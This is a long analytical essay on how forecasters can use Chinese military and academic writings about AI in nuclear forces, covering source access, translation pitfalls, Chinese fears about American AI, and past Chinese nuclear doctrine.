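The sample is loosely defined. The opening pages describe the "more than 100" items as journal articles, but according to the appendix they also include news and commentary. The references include a 2019 article and at least two articles from a journal that is not among the 16. Many of the journals do not offer full texts online, so the team relied on abstracts or summaries for some articles, but it does not say how many.

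The review's main finding is that PLA authors write mostly about kill chains, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. They want AI to speed up individual steps, combine information from land, sea, air and other domains, coordinate groups of drones, and move data faster. *PLA Daily* ran one or two articles a month on the subject. Logistics came second, with far fewer studies. Wang and colleagues found reports from actual units about logistics, but for faster decision-making and cooperating machines they found only concepts and no evidence of systems in use.

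PLA authors complain of too little real battlefield data and of officers who do not understand AI. They also worry about enemy tampering, false outputs, and "information cocoons" in which a commander sees only what the software shows. But the team found little on several dangers that foreign specialists often discuss, including escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and AI that escapes human control. Among the exceptions, Shi Haiming of the National University of Defense Technology and two co-authors warned that autonomous weapons could set off an arms race and make military intervention easier, although their example was "an individual hegemonic country".

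### What a silence can mean

Wang and colleagues suggest three explanations for why PLA researchers publish almost nothing on escalation, but say they cannot tell which is right. The researchers may lack interest in the risk or fail to appreciate it, they may discuss it only in classified or internal journals, or the PLA may regard it as a subject for civilians. The difference matters to a nuclear forecast because a force that has studied escalation in secret may build safeguards that a force with no interest in it would not.

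A more mundane explanation is that the team looked in the wrong journals. All 16 are technical journals, not strategy journals. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility for a gap in medical and rescue logistics, but not for the one on escalation. Engineers writing about how to resist radar jamming have little reason to discuss how wars escalate, and American papers on jamming probably don't discuss it either. A fairer test would compare PLA engineers with American engineers and PLA strategists with American strategists. Reading only abstracts makes the problem worse, because engineers tend to put warnings about escalation in their closing paragraphs, if anywhere.

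The team's argument that its journals are representative is inconclusive because it relies on their contents matching the PLA's stated goal of AI-enabled kill chains. A sample judged by its agreement with official goals is unlikely to reveal what PLA authors think about anything else.

Other collections suggest that the choice of journals explains at least part of the silence. In the 59 articles Bresnick collected, many authors feared that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war, and over three-quarters of the articles came from journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies. The October 2021 paper on cyberattacks against nuclear systems, by analysts at the National University of Defense Technology, also appeared in a journal outside RAND's list. However, all of these publications are from before 2024, so PLA authors could have stopped writing about the subject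 since then.

The evidence that would separate the explanations lies mostly outside the 16 journals:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong journals | PLA authors discuss escalation in strategy journals from the same 19 months | The same silence in those journals |
| Lack of interest | No mention in textbooks or officer courses, and no safeguards in equipment tenders | Exercises that rehearse AI errors in a crisis |
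| Classified channels | Known authors stay in their posts but stop publishing on it; open papers cite restricted reports | The same authors keep publishing openly |
| Left to civilians | PLA bodies fund, cite or co-write civilian studies of escalation | PLA planners ignore civilian work |

The first row takes the least work to test, so it should come first. An analyst could search *National Defense Technology* and a few strategy journals for January 2024 to July 2025, then check the authors' employers. The analyst could start with Zhu Qichao's February 2025 article in *People's Tribune* on the weaponisation of AI, which Saalman cites among writings that raise such concerns. More than one explanation may be true, since some PLA researchers may be uninterested while others write classified studies. Until someone runs the search, the silence is very weak evidence of how the PLA would use AI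 in nuclear forces.

### Access to CNKI since 2023

Foreign access to CNKI became a problem while researchers were building these collections. China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into the company in May 2022, and the copyright issues that followed led to limits on some journal articles. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, began its own in June 2022. It was looking for "sensitive information" about major projects and core technologies, according to South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*.

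*The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (Council on East Asian Libraries, 2023) records that CNKI suspended foreign downloads of dissertations, conference proceedings, patents and statistics on 1 April 2023. Bresnick had captured his results two days earlier. According to CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that China restricted databases partly because US think-tank studies had alarmed Beijing, and named Bresnick's employer among those think tanks.

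Most of the material became available again, but at different times at different institutions. The University of Hong Kong regained access to dissertations and conference papers on 1 July 2023, according to HKU Libraries' *Important Notice* (2023). The University of California regained access to dissertations in spring 2024. Patents were still suspended in the April 2024 version of *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), a status chart by East View, CNKI's distributor in North America and the UK.

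Journals stayed online throughout, but some articles were missing. CNKI removed them to review their copyright, and users could no longer find them in a search, according to California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). The librarians' joint statement had asked CNKI to stop deleting such entries so that researchers could at least see that a text existed. Gaps are also hard to spot because the distributor removed coverage information from its list of CNKI journals in 2021, according to Ex Libris' *360 KB* (2021).

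Foreign universities can still subscribe to China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) in 2026. The University of Manchester, for example, renewed its CNKI e-book service in May (*China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) E-Books service*, 2026). According to Messingschlager's *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (2026), access was restored in April 2024 but, like access to other Chinese sources, can be withdrawn at any time. Forecasters who need patents or complete runs of a journal should ask their library what it can access before designing a study around them.

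These changes can distort comparisons across years. Suppose a search in March 2023 returned 40 articles on nuclear AI from 2021 and 2022, and the same search today returns only 34 from those years. It also returns 34 from 2024 and 2025. Interest looks steady if we compare today's figures, but seems to have fallen if we compare the later 34 with the original 40. Some later articles may also have been removed, perhaps more than six, so interest could even have risen. Researchers can measure the loss only if they kept the first list.

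Analysts also cannot assume that the missing articles are a random sample. Messingschlager cites research that found that only about 80 per cent of links to Chinese policy documents still worked after two years, and that availability differed between policies on daily life and those on national security. If nuclear articles disappear faster than others, dividing their number by the total number of military AI articles will not correct for the loss. Messingschlager recommends that researchers save the original files, record when and how they accessed them, and publish a statement of what they could not access.

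Other sources have shrunk as well. Exovera's *PLA Service and Theater Command Articles Published in January 2025* (2025) found that the armed forces section of the PLA's English-language website had stopped carrying new articles about its services and regional commands. A corpus built from those pages would make it look as if the services and commands stopped publishing in 2025, even if they continued to publish in Chinese.

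### Translation and citation errors

English versions of the same Chinese phrase can differ enough to look like separate ideas. In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi said that AI gave the PLA a chance for 弯道超车, literally "overtaking on a bend". Su and Yuan translate this as "change paradigms", and Bresnick as "overtake [competitors] on the curve". Bresnick's notes also give the broadcaster's article two different English titles, so a reader could easily take it for two articles.

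Official translations vary too. Su and Yuan note that China's 2015 defence white paper already used 智能化, but the English version translated it as "smart". Anyone who searched English versions for "intelligentized" would miss this use and date the idea too late. Bresnick warns that 安全 can mean "safety" or "security". In nuclear matters, safety might mean preventing accidents, and security might mean keeping out saboteurs.

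Machine translation is good enough for choosing which of several hundred abstracts to read in full, but it is riskier for the sentences on which a forecast depends. Software that misses the context could translate 核指控, short for "nuclear command and control", as "nuclear accusation", because 指控 is also a common word for "accusation". Errors of tense and subject are harder to notice. Chinese verbs don't change with tense and writers often omit the subject, so a fluent translation can confuse a planned system with an existing one, or China with armies in general. Someone who knows both Chinese and the subject matter should therefore check every quotation that matters, and the analyst should print the original beside it.

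An article in War on the Rocks calls on the US government to restore public access to its Open Source Enterprise, formerly the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. That would give outside analysts more translations to compare with their own.

Inconsistent romanization can make one author look like two. In one footnote, Saalman writes the author 龙坤 as "Wang K." for a 2020 article on AI, cyber operations and nuclear 安全, and as "Long K." for a 2022 article on the risks of military AI. The surname 龙 is Long. Someone working from the English would count two experts where there is probably one, and would not find the earlier article by searching for Long. Chinese names are often shared, so matching characters don't prove that both articles are by the same person, and the analyst should also compare employers.

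The RAND review has similar errors. It spells the name of a general, 吕运成, as "Lu Yuanchen" instead of the standard "Lü Yuncheng". Two of its references name a journal on the list of 16 but link to a different journal's website, which leaves some doubt about where the articles appeared. Saalman and Bresnick give different publishers and dates for Zhang Dongdong's 2022 article on AI and strategic stability, perhaps because one of them used a reposted copy. Recording titles, authors and journals in Chinese characters, and comparing the characters to remove duplicates, prevents most of these errors.

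Some citation errors also change how much weight a claim deserves. For example, China Brief attributes the phrase "unilaterally assured destruction" to *PLA Daily*, but its footnote cites a journal article. An analyst can search both texts for the likely Chinese wording, 单方面确保摧毁. If it appears only in the journal article, the newspaper piece is weaker evidence of what the PLA fears.

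## What Chinese authors say about AI in nuclear forces

Most Chinese writing about AI and nuclear weapons is about American AI. Chinese experts ask whether US sensors and software could find China's missiles before China can fire them, and they write much less about AI in China's own forces. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, notes that public information on China's own use is hard to find. This literature is therefore better evidence of what worries Chinese experts than of what Chinese engineers are building.

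### Finding the launchers and submarines

In March 2025 Ding and Jiang, two Shanghai academics, explained how American AI could weaken China's ability to retaliate. In their account, software sorts images and signals from satellites, drones and other sensors to find missile bases, silos and submarines. It also identifies where mobile launchers patrol and tracks them as they move. The United States could then destroy many of these weapons in a first strike, leaving fewer missiles for its missile defences to stop. AI would improve those defences too. Ding and Jiang conclude that Washington would have a stronger motive to strike first, a condition specialists call low crisis stability.

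The July 2021 *PLA Daily* opinion piece raised the same fear about drone swarms. The Jamestown Foundation did not name the piece's authors in its June 2025 survey of the debate, but Yuan's footnotes appear to identify them as Xu Lin, Lo Bingchi and Fan Huafeng. A March 2019 article in the *Journal of International Security Studies* had already expressed a similar fear about American precision-guided weapons.

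Jia and Wang doubted in 2020 that drones could destroy hardened silos or search whole oceans. They added that drones have a shorter range than ballistic missiles, and that launchers can hide in mountain caves and other remote places.

Even a drone that can't destroy a launcher can endanger it by reporting its position to someone with a missile. China's silos already show up on commercial satellite images, so AI adds little to the danger they face. The dispute is mainly about mobile launchers and submarines, and it depends on how large an area the searcher has to cover. Some analysts in the Jamestown Foundation survey suggest that cheap underwater drones could wait at the narrow passages that submarines use to reach their patrol areas, then follow them. Jia and Wang's point about the size of the ocean is a weaker objection to that plan.

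The survey presents the plan partly as something China could do to the United States, which has 14 ballistic missile submarines to China's six. Forecasters would therefore need to record the plan as an argument for Chinese counterforce as well as a Chinese fear.

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng were calmer in an August 2018 report for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). According to Saalman, they wrote that the instability AI brings is "not completely unsolvable" at the technical level, and gave the example of a country that hardens its silos to withstand a first strike. They also expected better reconnaissance to help countries that distrust each other by giving leaders more credible information about the other side's intentions. This is plausible when reconnaissance shows that nobody is preparing to attack, but the same satellites can be used to look for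 launchers.

Yuan cites the same 2018 report for the more pessimistic claim that distrust and uncertainty will drive an arms race in military AI. The report may well contain both claims, so anyone counting optimistic and pessimistic sources from English summaries could put it in either group.

### The *New York Times* review and the 90-second claim

On 23 November 2026, the *New York Times* published a review by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Chinese researchers warned in these studies that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Buckley also interviewed experts and former US officials. Sun Chenghao of CISS wrote to the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing.

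The most widely repeated claim comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main institute for doctrine. They wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less" by building AI and other technologies into the process. This estimate is not a Chinese target, and it does not mean that Chinese leaders would have 90 seconds to respond to an attack.

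The meaning had shifted a week later, when Ibrahim (2026), in *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر* (roughly "Beijing sounds the alarm"), wrote in the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* that American AI could shrink the time available for decisions in nuclear crises to 90 seconds. Ibrahim ends by presenting this as a danger to the whole world. But the time one government needs to decide differs from the time an attack leaves another government to decide, and ordering a launch sooner does not shorten the missile's flight.

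Neither Stanciuc nor Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, names the two researchers or their article, or explains how they arrived at 90 seconds. The starting figure of 15 to 30 minutes resembles the flight time of incoming missiles, so the researchers may have compared the time an attack leaves for a decision with the time software would need to recommend one.

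Ding and Jiang give a similar figure, citing an October 2020 article in *Aviation Week & Space Technology*. They write that a team at Carnegie Mellon University used space assets, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They use the figure in a passage on nuclear decisions but do not say what kind of decision the team timed. The team probably timed the passing of targets to conventional artillery, which the US Army was testing that autumn. There is no evidence that the Academy's researchers relied on the same article, but their estimate could easily have a similar origin, which their footnotes would confirm or rule out.

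Even if the estimate is right, faster US decisions would threaten China's mobile launchers less than it suggests. If a launcher drives away at 60 kilometres an hour after US sensors spot it, the decision takes 15 to 30 minutes and the missile flies for 30, the launcher will be 45 to 60 kilometres away when the warhead arrives. With a 90-second decision, it would still be about 32 kilometres away. Decision speed would matter much more for weapons that are already close or that can receive a new target in flight. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, seems to have had something like this in mind when he warned, according to Ibrahim, that Washington might become able to strike as soon as it detected the missiles moving.

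Noude cautions that the review reports fears and does not prove that AI can already locate Chinese missiles. The review also contains no official statement from Beijing. The news accounts do not explain how Buckley chose the "more than 100" studies he read or how many of them express the main fear, so forecasters cannot use that figure to estimate how many Chinese researchers share it.

Six months earlier, Yuan had found that Chinese experts were generally confident that strategic stability can last, because nuclear-armed states can harden, hide and duplicate their forces. Opinion may have become more pessimistic since then, but it is at least as likely that the two authors read different texts, or that a newspaper gave more space to the alarming ones. Yuan gives no reference for the paragraph describing this confidence, so the finding would be hard to check.

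### Early warning and decision support

The Chinese case for AI in early warning starts from information overload. A 2021 article in the *Journal of Intelligence*, summarised by the Jamestown Foundation, argues that a commander who receives too many reports about an enemy's actions may be unable to decide quickly. Software could screen the reports, separate real warnings from false ones and suggest responses. According to Saalman, an academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that more reliable warning would reduce the danger of misjudgement.

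The objections concern the data, starting with the lack of real examples to train on. This would also make it hard for engineers to prove that a model works. To be 95 per cent confident that it raises a false alarm less than once in 10,000 harmless events, they would need to test it on roughly 30,000 of them without an error. Simulations can supply that many, but real events may differ from the simulated ones in ways nobody anticipated.

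An enemy can also corrupt the data. *PLA Daily* warned about data poisoning, which an enemy could begin years before a crisis. Ding and Jiang discuss false radar signals and jammed communications, which an enemy would use during one. The October 2021 paper in *Information Security and Communications Privacy* adds deepfakes. Someone could fake a video or recording of a senior leader and let another country's intelligence service find it. This would mislead human analysts as well as software, so removing AI from the warning system would not prevent this.

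According to Noude, two Chinese military institutes published an analysis in 2026 of how AI could amplify false data. Ibrahim describes it as a warning to the PLA against relying on AI too hastily, because commanders might act on wrong machine assessments. If so, it is one of the more useful texts in the debate, since most authors discuss the danger in American systems. But Ibrahim mixes reporting with analysis and does not name the institutes, so the description needs checking against the original.

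Even with perfect data, trust would remain a problem. Zhang Dongdong argued in 2022 that AI is a "black box". Yuan takes this to mean that neither side in a crisis could predict what the other's software would recommend. Ding and Jiang focus more on the opposite danger, that people trust machines too much. They give psychological reasons, including that people resent betrayal by a machine less than betrayal by a person, and forget that a new system may lack the old one's safety checks. Their example is the Israeli military's Lavender system in Gaza, whose operators said they did little more than approve its choices of target. Ding and Jiang expect operators to do the same in a nuclear crisis.

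Ding and Jiang recommend that China improve its early warning and command systems. They argue that this would allow more time for decisions and make information more accurate, and so make crises more stable. In their account, then, American decision-support software makes mistaken escalation more likely, while Chinese improvements make it less likely. One possible reason for the difference is that a country that fears losing its missiles gains more from early and accurate warning than one that doesn't. But their own objections, such as scarce training data and excessive trust in machines, apply to Chinese software too.

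Su and Yuan found an apparent general consensus among Chinese policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should only assist strategic command, with humans making the final decision. They also quote a text whose author thinks it is technically possible to build more autonomous launchers that would strengthen the "autonomous strike capability" (自主打击能力) of nuclear weapons. The author names the obstacles as reliability, law, morality, public opinion and whether the military would trust such a system. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether "autonomous" means a launcher that drives and aims itself or one that fires by itself. The passage is therefore weak evidence for delegated launch authority, but it shows that a Chinese author could discuss greater autonomy in print and treat the remaining barriers as practical and legal.

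### Cyberattacks on command systems

In an October 2021 paper, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology feared attacks that would "paralyze" (瘫痪) nuclear weapons systems. A leader who sees the command network failing has to guess whether a nuclear attack will follow, and if the leader waits, the order to retaliate may no longer get through.

AI helps attackers search for weaknesses and rewrite malicious code so that defenders fail to recognise it. The Jamestown Foundation reports a Chinese concern that terrorists or other outsiders could use "smart intrusions" (智能入侵) to set nuclear-armed countries against each other. Huang's 2020 article on intelligent weapons cites US cyber sabotage of North Korea's weapons programme under Presidents Bush and Obama as an example of what China might face.

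The same methods help the defender, who can search the network for weaknesses and repair them first. The 2021 *Journal of Intelligence* article recommends spare links in information networks, defences tailored to each facility, and a layout that outsiders find hard to predict or map. Another text that Su and Yuan quote, probably a 2022 article by Han Hongtao in *National Defense Technology*, suggests building networks that repair themselves after an attack.

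Neither side of this argument has much evidence about who would gain more. The proposals for defence are easier to accept, however, because most of them make sense whatever AI turns out to do. Spare communication links, for example, also protect against bombs and broken cables, so if China adds them, a forecaster can't infer that fear of AI was the reason.

### Getting past missile defences

Chinese authors seem to disagree least about using AI in the missiles themselves. According to Noude, some of the studies in Buckley's review examine how AI could help hypersonic weapons and ballistic missiles evade defences, with a focus on the Rocket Force. An engineering text quoted by Su and Yuan calls AI "an excellent direction" for improving missile guidance. It proposes adding AI to a missile's onboard radar so that the missile can recognise its target despite jamming and coordinate with other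 missiles.

The case for using AI to help missiles evade interceptors follows from the fear that few of China's missiles would survive an attack. The United States would not have enough interceptors to stop them all if most survived, but if only a few did, each interceptor would matter more, and so would each missile's ability to dodge. Ding and Jiang describe the US Missile Defense Agency's plans to use machine learning to track objects and tell targets apart, which gives Chinese engineers a specific problem to work on.

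AI in missile guidance raises fewer questions about human control than AI in launch decisions, because a person has already ordered the launch. Engineers can also test it by flying a missile against a dummy defence many times, whereas nobody can rehearse a real nuclear warning. Most of the Chinese literature on AI in guidance does not distinguish nuclear from conventional missiles, so an article about a better seeker may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, even if the Rocket Force pays for it.

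### Verifying disarmament

A smaller group of authors wants to use AI for arms control. Chen and Zhu suggested in 2018 that it could help supervise and verify nuclear facilities. The Dalian academic thought that more efficient checks on arsenals would bind countries more tightly to their agreements.

In 2025 a team at the China Institute of Atomic Energy described a system that uses deep learning to tell real warheads from fakes during an inspection, the *South China Morning Post* reported. The radiation that proves an object is a warhead also reveals its design, so the team combined the classifier with a zero-knowledge protocol, a procedure that lets one side prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. They trained the software on simulated data.

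This work on inspections is easy to confuse with research on early warning radar, which also has to separate warheads from decoys, because a search for AI that recognises warheads would return both. But an inspector holds a detector close to a stationary object with the owner's permission, while a radar has minutes to classify a fast object hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Progress on one is therefore weak evidence of progress on the other. Progress on inspection technology is also weak evidence of whether China would accept inspections, which is a political decision.

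### American systems from American sources

This literature is difficult to use mainly because its authors often learn about nuclear AI from the United States. Ding and Jiang's three paragraphs on AI in American nuclear operations have eleven footnotes, all to English-language sources, including the *Washington Post*, Reuters, the *National Interest* and a 2015 journal article by two American academics. As Ding and Jiang describe them, some of the examples do not involve AI, such as an upgrade to the data storage of a US command network and new components that help a warhead detonate at the right moment.

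Ding and Jiang's sources on China are also public. They cite a 2017 state television web page for the DF-41 missile. They cite a 2023 paper in the Chinese *Journal of Radars* and an English-language newspaper article about Chinese scientists' work for advances in detecting submarines. Their footnotes give no reason to think they have inside knowledge, although scholars who had it might still have to cite public sources.

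A description of American nuclear command systems can come to look like a description of Chinese ones when later texts repeat it without its context. Ding and Jiang, for example, write that nuclear command systems in the United States and other countries increasingly rely on expert systems and machine learning, citing a 2019 article by Mark Fitzpatrick in the journal *Survival*. Su and Yuan quote an almost identical sentence from a Chinese text about the command systems of "nuclear powers". Yuan's 2026 brief repeats the sentence in a section about military AI in China, but omits the words "of nuclear powers". Someone who read only the brief could reasonably conclude that China's command system already relies on AI, which the earlier versions don't support.

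Su and Yuan say explicitly that two PLA analysts were following a 2019 article by James Johnson in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* when they listed possible nuclear uses of AI, from better command links to harder-to-jam missiles. The list shows that the analysts read Johnson and thought his categories worth repeating, but it does not show that China plans to develop these uses.

The surveys also overlap. Jingdong Yuan co-wrote the 2023 bibliography and wrote the 2026 brief alone, and the two contain very similar lists of the risks of AI. The brief cites articles from December 2024 and February 2025 to support its list, although most of the list was already in print in 2023. Its footnote for the claim that American AI would undermine crisis stability and speed up an arms race reads only "Chinese sources here", evidently a placeholder. Both the brief and the Jamestown Foundation survey cite Ding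 and Jiang, so their agreement is partly based on the same article.

CISS is another source that is easy to overcount. Besides the 2018 report and Sun's comment to the *New York Times*, it published a 2019 article on how AI could strengthen counterforce. In July 2026 it released *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI*, a podcast episode with Lu Chuanying of Tongji University and Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The published introduction leaves open whether AI will strengthen stability or raise the risk of miscalculation. A discussion in English with a UN researcher is better evidence of what Chinese experts want to discuss with foreigners, including the resumed US–Chinese dialogue on AI, than of what the Rocket Force is doing.

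If China's leaders believe that American AI will expose their missiles, they may act on that belief even if it comes from an exaggerated article in an American magazine. But readers cannot tell from the texts how they would respond.

### Four kinds of statement

Forecasters can avoid much of this confusion by sorting the statements into four types before using them: descriptions of what American forces have or might build, arguments about what those capabilities could do to Chinese forces, proposals for what China should do, and reports of what people in China have designed, built or tested.

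The unit of analysis should be the sentence or passage, because one article can contain several kinds of statement. Ding and Jiang's article appears in three of the four groups in this table.

| Statement | Author, institution or journal, and date | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The United States could decide on nuclear use in 90 seconds or less | Two researchers, Academy of Military Science, in the November 2026 review | Description of the US |
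| US and other nuclear command systems rely increasingly on machine learning | Ding and Jiang, Shanghai universities, March 2025 | Description of the US |
| AI could improve command links, targeting and missile delivery | Two PLA analysts following Johnson, between 2019 and 2023 | Description of nuclear powers, mostly from a Western source |
| American AI could expose missile bases and submarines | Ding and Jiang, March 2025 | Threat to China |
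| Drone swarms could destroy the means of retaliation | Xu, Lo and Fan, *PLA Daily*, July 2021 | Threat to China |
| Drones cannot destroy silos or search whole oceans | Jia and Wang, Peking University's journal, 2020 | Threat to China, which the authors doubt |
| Fast cyberattacks increase the pressure to launch | Analysts, National University of Defense Technology, October 2021 | Threat to any nuclear state, including China |
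| Improve early warning and command systems | Ding and Jiang, March 2025 | Proposal for China |
| Add spare links and make networks harder to map | *Journal of Intelligence*, 2021 | Proposal for China |
| Harden silos to survive a first strike | Chen and Zhu, Tsinghua University, August 2018 | Proposal for nuclear states in general |
| Radar can pick up tiny movements of the sea surface caused by sound | Deng and colleagues, *Journal of Radars*, 2023 | Report of Chinese work, not necessarily using AI |
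| Deep learning can tell warheads from fakes in inspections | China Institute of Atomic Energy, 2025 | Report of Chinese work |

The last group is the smallest, and neither of its entries concerns the command of nuclear forces. This is partly because most of the surveys concentrate on strategy and policy, and RAND read technical journals but found little on escalation. A forecaster interested in missile guidance would find many more reports of Chinese work in engineering journals.

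Descriptions of threats, proposals and reports of work support different inferences. A threat can suggest which countermeasures China has a motive to develop, but not which one its leaders will choose. If they share the fear about mobile launchers, they could build more missiles, hide them better, put more of them at sea or prepare to launch on warning, and only some of these need AI. A proposal shows which option one author prefers. A report of work shows that technical work is under way, though perhaps only on a university computer.

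Descriptions of the United States are the least informative about China on their own. They are more useful when the same author also recommends copying or countering the American system, as Ding and Jiang do with early warning. Without such a recommendation, the 90-second estimate is equally consistent with China wanting to match American speed and with China preferring to bury its missiles deeper.

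Some texts cannot be classified until someone reads the original. The most important of these is two military institutes' 2026 analysis of false data. If the institutes tested Chinese software and found that it amplified errors, the paper reports Chinese work and is strong evidence that the PLA is at least experimenting. If they summarised American papers on the subject, it should be classed as a description, even if its conclusion sounds worried.

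## Whether earlier Chinese writings predicted nuclear decisions

China has not announced or visibly made any decision about AI in its nuclear forces, so nobody can yet check whether Chinese articles on the subject predict such decisions. But foreign analysts have used Chinese publications to forecast China's other nuclear decisions for at least thirty years, and many of those forecasts are now old enough to check.

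### War-fighting ideas in the 1990s

In the winter 1995/96 issue of *International Security*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston reported that many Chinese military strategists wanted more than a small force able to destroy a few enemy cities. They favoured "limited deterrence", meaning enough nuclear weapons of different kinds to hit military targets and control escalation during a nuclear war. Johnston also noted that China lacked the forces for this and would need more accurate missiles, shorter-range nuclear weapons and a way to detect an attack early.

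A forecast that China would soon build such a force would have been wrong for about twenty years. In 2010, M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros argued in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* that China still wanted only to be sure it could retaliate and inflict unacceptable damage. They were responding to analysts who thought China's first road-mobile intercontinental missiles might be a step towards nuclear war-fighting.

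China has since acquired or started work on several items on the strategists' list. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), a study from a US nuclear weapons laboratory, judges that China is probably adopting early warning counterstrike and considering more tactical nuclear weapons. *The Bomb is Back* (Tong Zhao, 2026) describes the current changes as the "delayed realization" of what the PLA had long wanted.

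The delay came mostly from the political leadership. According to Zhao, Deng Xiaoping said in 1985 that "the military should be patient". China developed a neutron bomb, a battlefield nuclear weapon, in 1988, but Deng and other senior officials decided not to deploy it. Cheng notes that US intelligence agencies worried for four decades that China would build a tactical nuclear arsenal, but it did not. The strategists' writings were a fair guide to what the PLA would ask for, but they could not be used to predict when a leader would agree. A forecast based on them would have failed if its deadline had been 2005 and partly succeeded if it had been 2025.

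### Exceptions to no first use

In the 2000s some Chinese officers and scholars argued that the no first use pledge should have exceptions. In July 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu of China's National Defense University told foreign reporters that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked its territory with conventional ones. A 2004 PLA textbook for the missile force, *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, did not go as far. As Cheng summarises it, the book lists situations in which China might make nuclear threats, including conventional attacks on nuclear plants or major cities and threats to the regime. It also reaffirms the pledge, so it seems to allow China to threaten first use but not to carry it out.

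Some Americans concluded that the pledge meant little. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said he could drive a truck through it. But the pledge is still official policy more than twenty years after the textbook came out, and the next major doctrinal text, the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, seemed to move away from the exceptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), a US research and advocacy group, found that the 2013 book appears to rule out using nuclear threats against non-nuclear military activity. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the book describes nuclear counterattack as the "sole form" in which China would use its nuclear forces in combat.

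Those who expected China to drop its no-first-use pledge have been wrong so far. China has not fought a war since 2004, so it is not known whether the textbook's exceptions would apply in one. Zhao writes that authoritative PLA documents describe nuclear threats as an option for deterring some conventional attacks, and that senior Chinese diplomats often do not know about these documents.

The debate may also have been partly for show. The 2013 textbook advises that deterrence sometimes works better "when different things are said by different people", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*. If Beijing let officers question the pledge to worry Washington, their articles would look much like those in a real policy debate. Cheng's paper mentions a similar suggestion, that the 2004 list of exceptions was a bluff to deter conventional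 attacks.

### The missing sentence of April 2013

On 16 April 2013 China published a defence white paper that, unlike all the previous ones, did not repeat the no-first-use pledge. Two days later, James Acton, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested in the *New York Times* that the policy might be changing (*Is China Changing Its Position on Nuclear Weapons?*, 2013). The argument was reasonable, because a government that drops a sentence it has always included often has a motive. A follow-up four days later, *Debating China's No-First-Use Commitment* (Acton 2013), noted that the pledge was also missing from a speech Xi Jinping had given to the missile force in December 2012.

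In a 2013 article for Pacific Forum CSIS, Major General Yao Yunzhu of the Academy of Military Science replied that the white paper had a new format. Earlier papers had covered all of defence policy, while this one covered only how China employs its armed forces. She added that it still described the missile force's job as deterring nuclear attacks and carrying out counterattacks, and that China had repeated its no-first-use pledge at a meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 22 April.

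Outside China, Fravel (2013), in *China Has Not (Yet) Changed Its Position on Nuclear Weapons*, thought Acton had misread the paper. Kulacki (2013), in *China Still Committed to No First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, blamed part of the misunderstanding on translation. The Belfer Center's *China's nuclear policy changing or not* predicted that the pledge would return in the next comprehensive white paper. China restated it in its 2015 defence white paper, and in 2019 and 2025.

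Acton could have found the explanation in an interview on 16 April, the day the paper came out. In it, Major General Chen Zhou, who had helped draft every Chinese defence white paper, explained why this one had a single theme. An omission is good evidence only when the new document is of the same kind as the old ones. The same caution applies to the 2025 white paper, which does not mention nuclear weapons when it discusses human control of AI.

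### Launching before the warheads land

The 2013 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a less official text published that December, gave a better clue to China's plans. It states that China "can" retaliate after confirming that an enemy has launched nuclear missiles but before the warheads explode. Gregory Kulacki, the China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, translated this passage. In *China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (2016), he inferred that military leaders might soon ask Xi to put missiles on high alert, perhaps while officials were drafting the next five-year plan.

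Kulacki had two other pieces of evidence. A week after Xi's December 2012 speech, the missile force's commander and political commissar published an article urging their troops to "maintain a high alert level", which surprised Chinese nuclear experts. In 2014 an internal military text mentioned plans to launch experimental early warning satellites. So the visit that Acton used as evidence about no first use instead gave a clue about how quickly China might launch.

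In 2017 Kulacki asked some of the textbook's authors what they had meant by writing that China "can" launch on warning. He reports in *Chinese Military Strategy* (Kulacki, 2017) that they meant only that doing so would not break the no first use pledge. They were not claiming that China had the necessary technology or announcing a plan. They had written for the Chinese defence establishment and political leaders, who would not have needed this explained.

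This makes the passage weaker than many foreign readers thought, but it was still a good guide to what followed. The 2015 defence white paper called for better strategic early warning. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers at the Rocket Force University of Engineering published at least four papers on early warning counterstrike, which they described as a way to respond without first absorbing a nuclear strike. By 2024 the US Department of Defense was reporting that China was pursuing this capability. China therefore began pursuing it at most eleven years after the passage appeared, and probably sooner, because the work must have started before the report.

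Cheng cites the four papers as a sign of growing research interest, but they probably came from one research group, which makes them weaker evidence than four independent papers would be. All four appear to share a co-author, Chen Guiming, whose name Cheng spells two ways in her footnotes. Judging by their titles, the papers are about how to evaluate a counterstrike system, which researchers can do on paper before anyone builds one.

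Cheng also infers too much from the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, which calls for high readiness but leaves out the passage on launching early. She suggests that China left it out to avoid committing itself to a launch before impact. But she attributes the 2020 edition to the Academy of Military Science, when it came from China's National Defense University. The passage may be missing only because different people wrote that edition.

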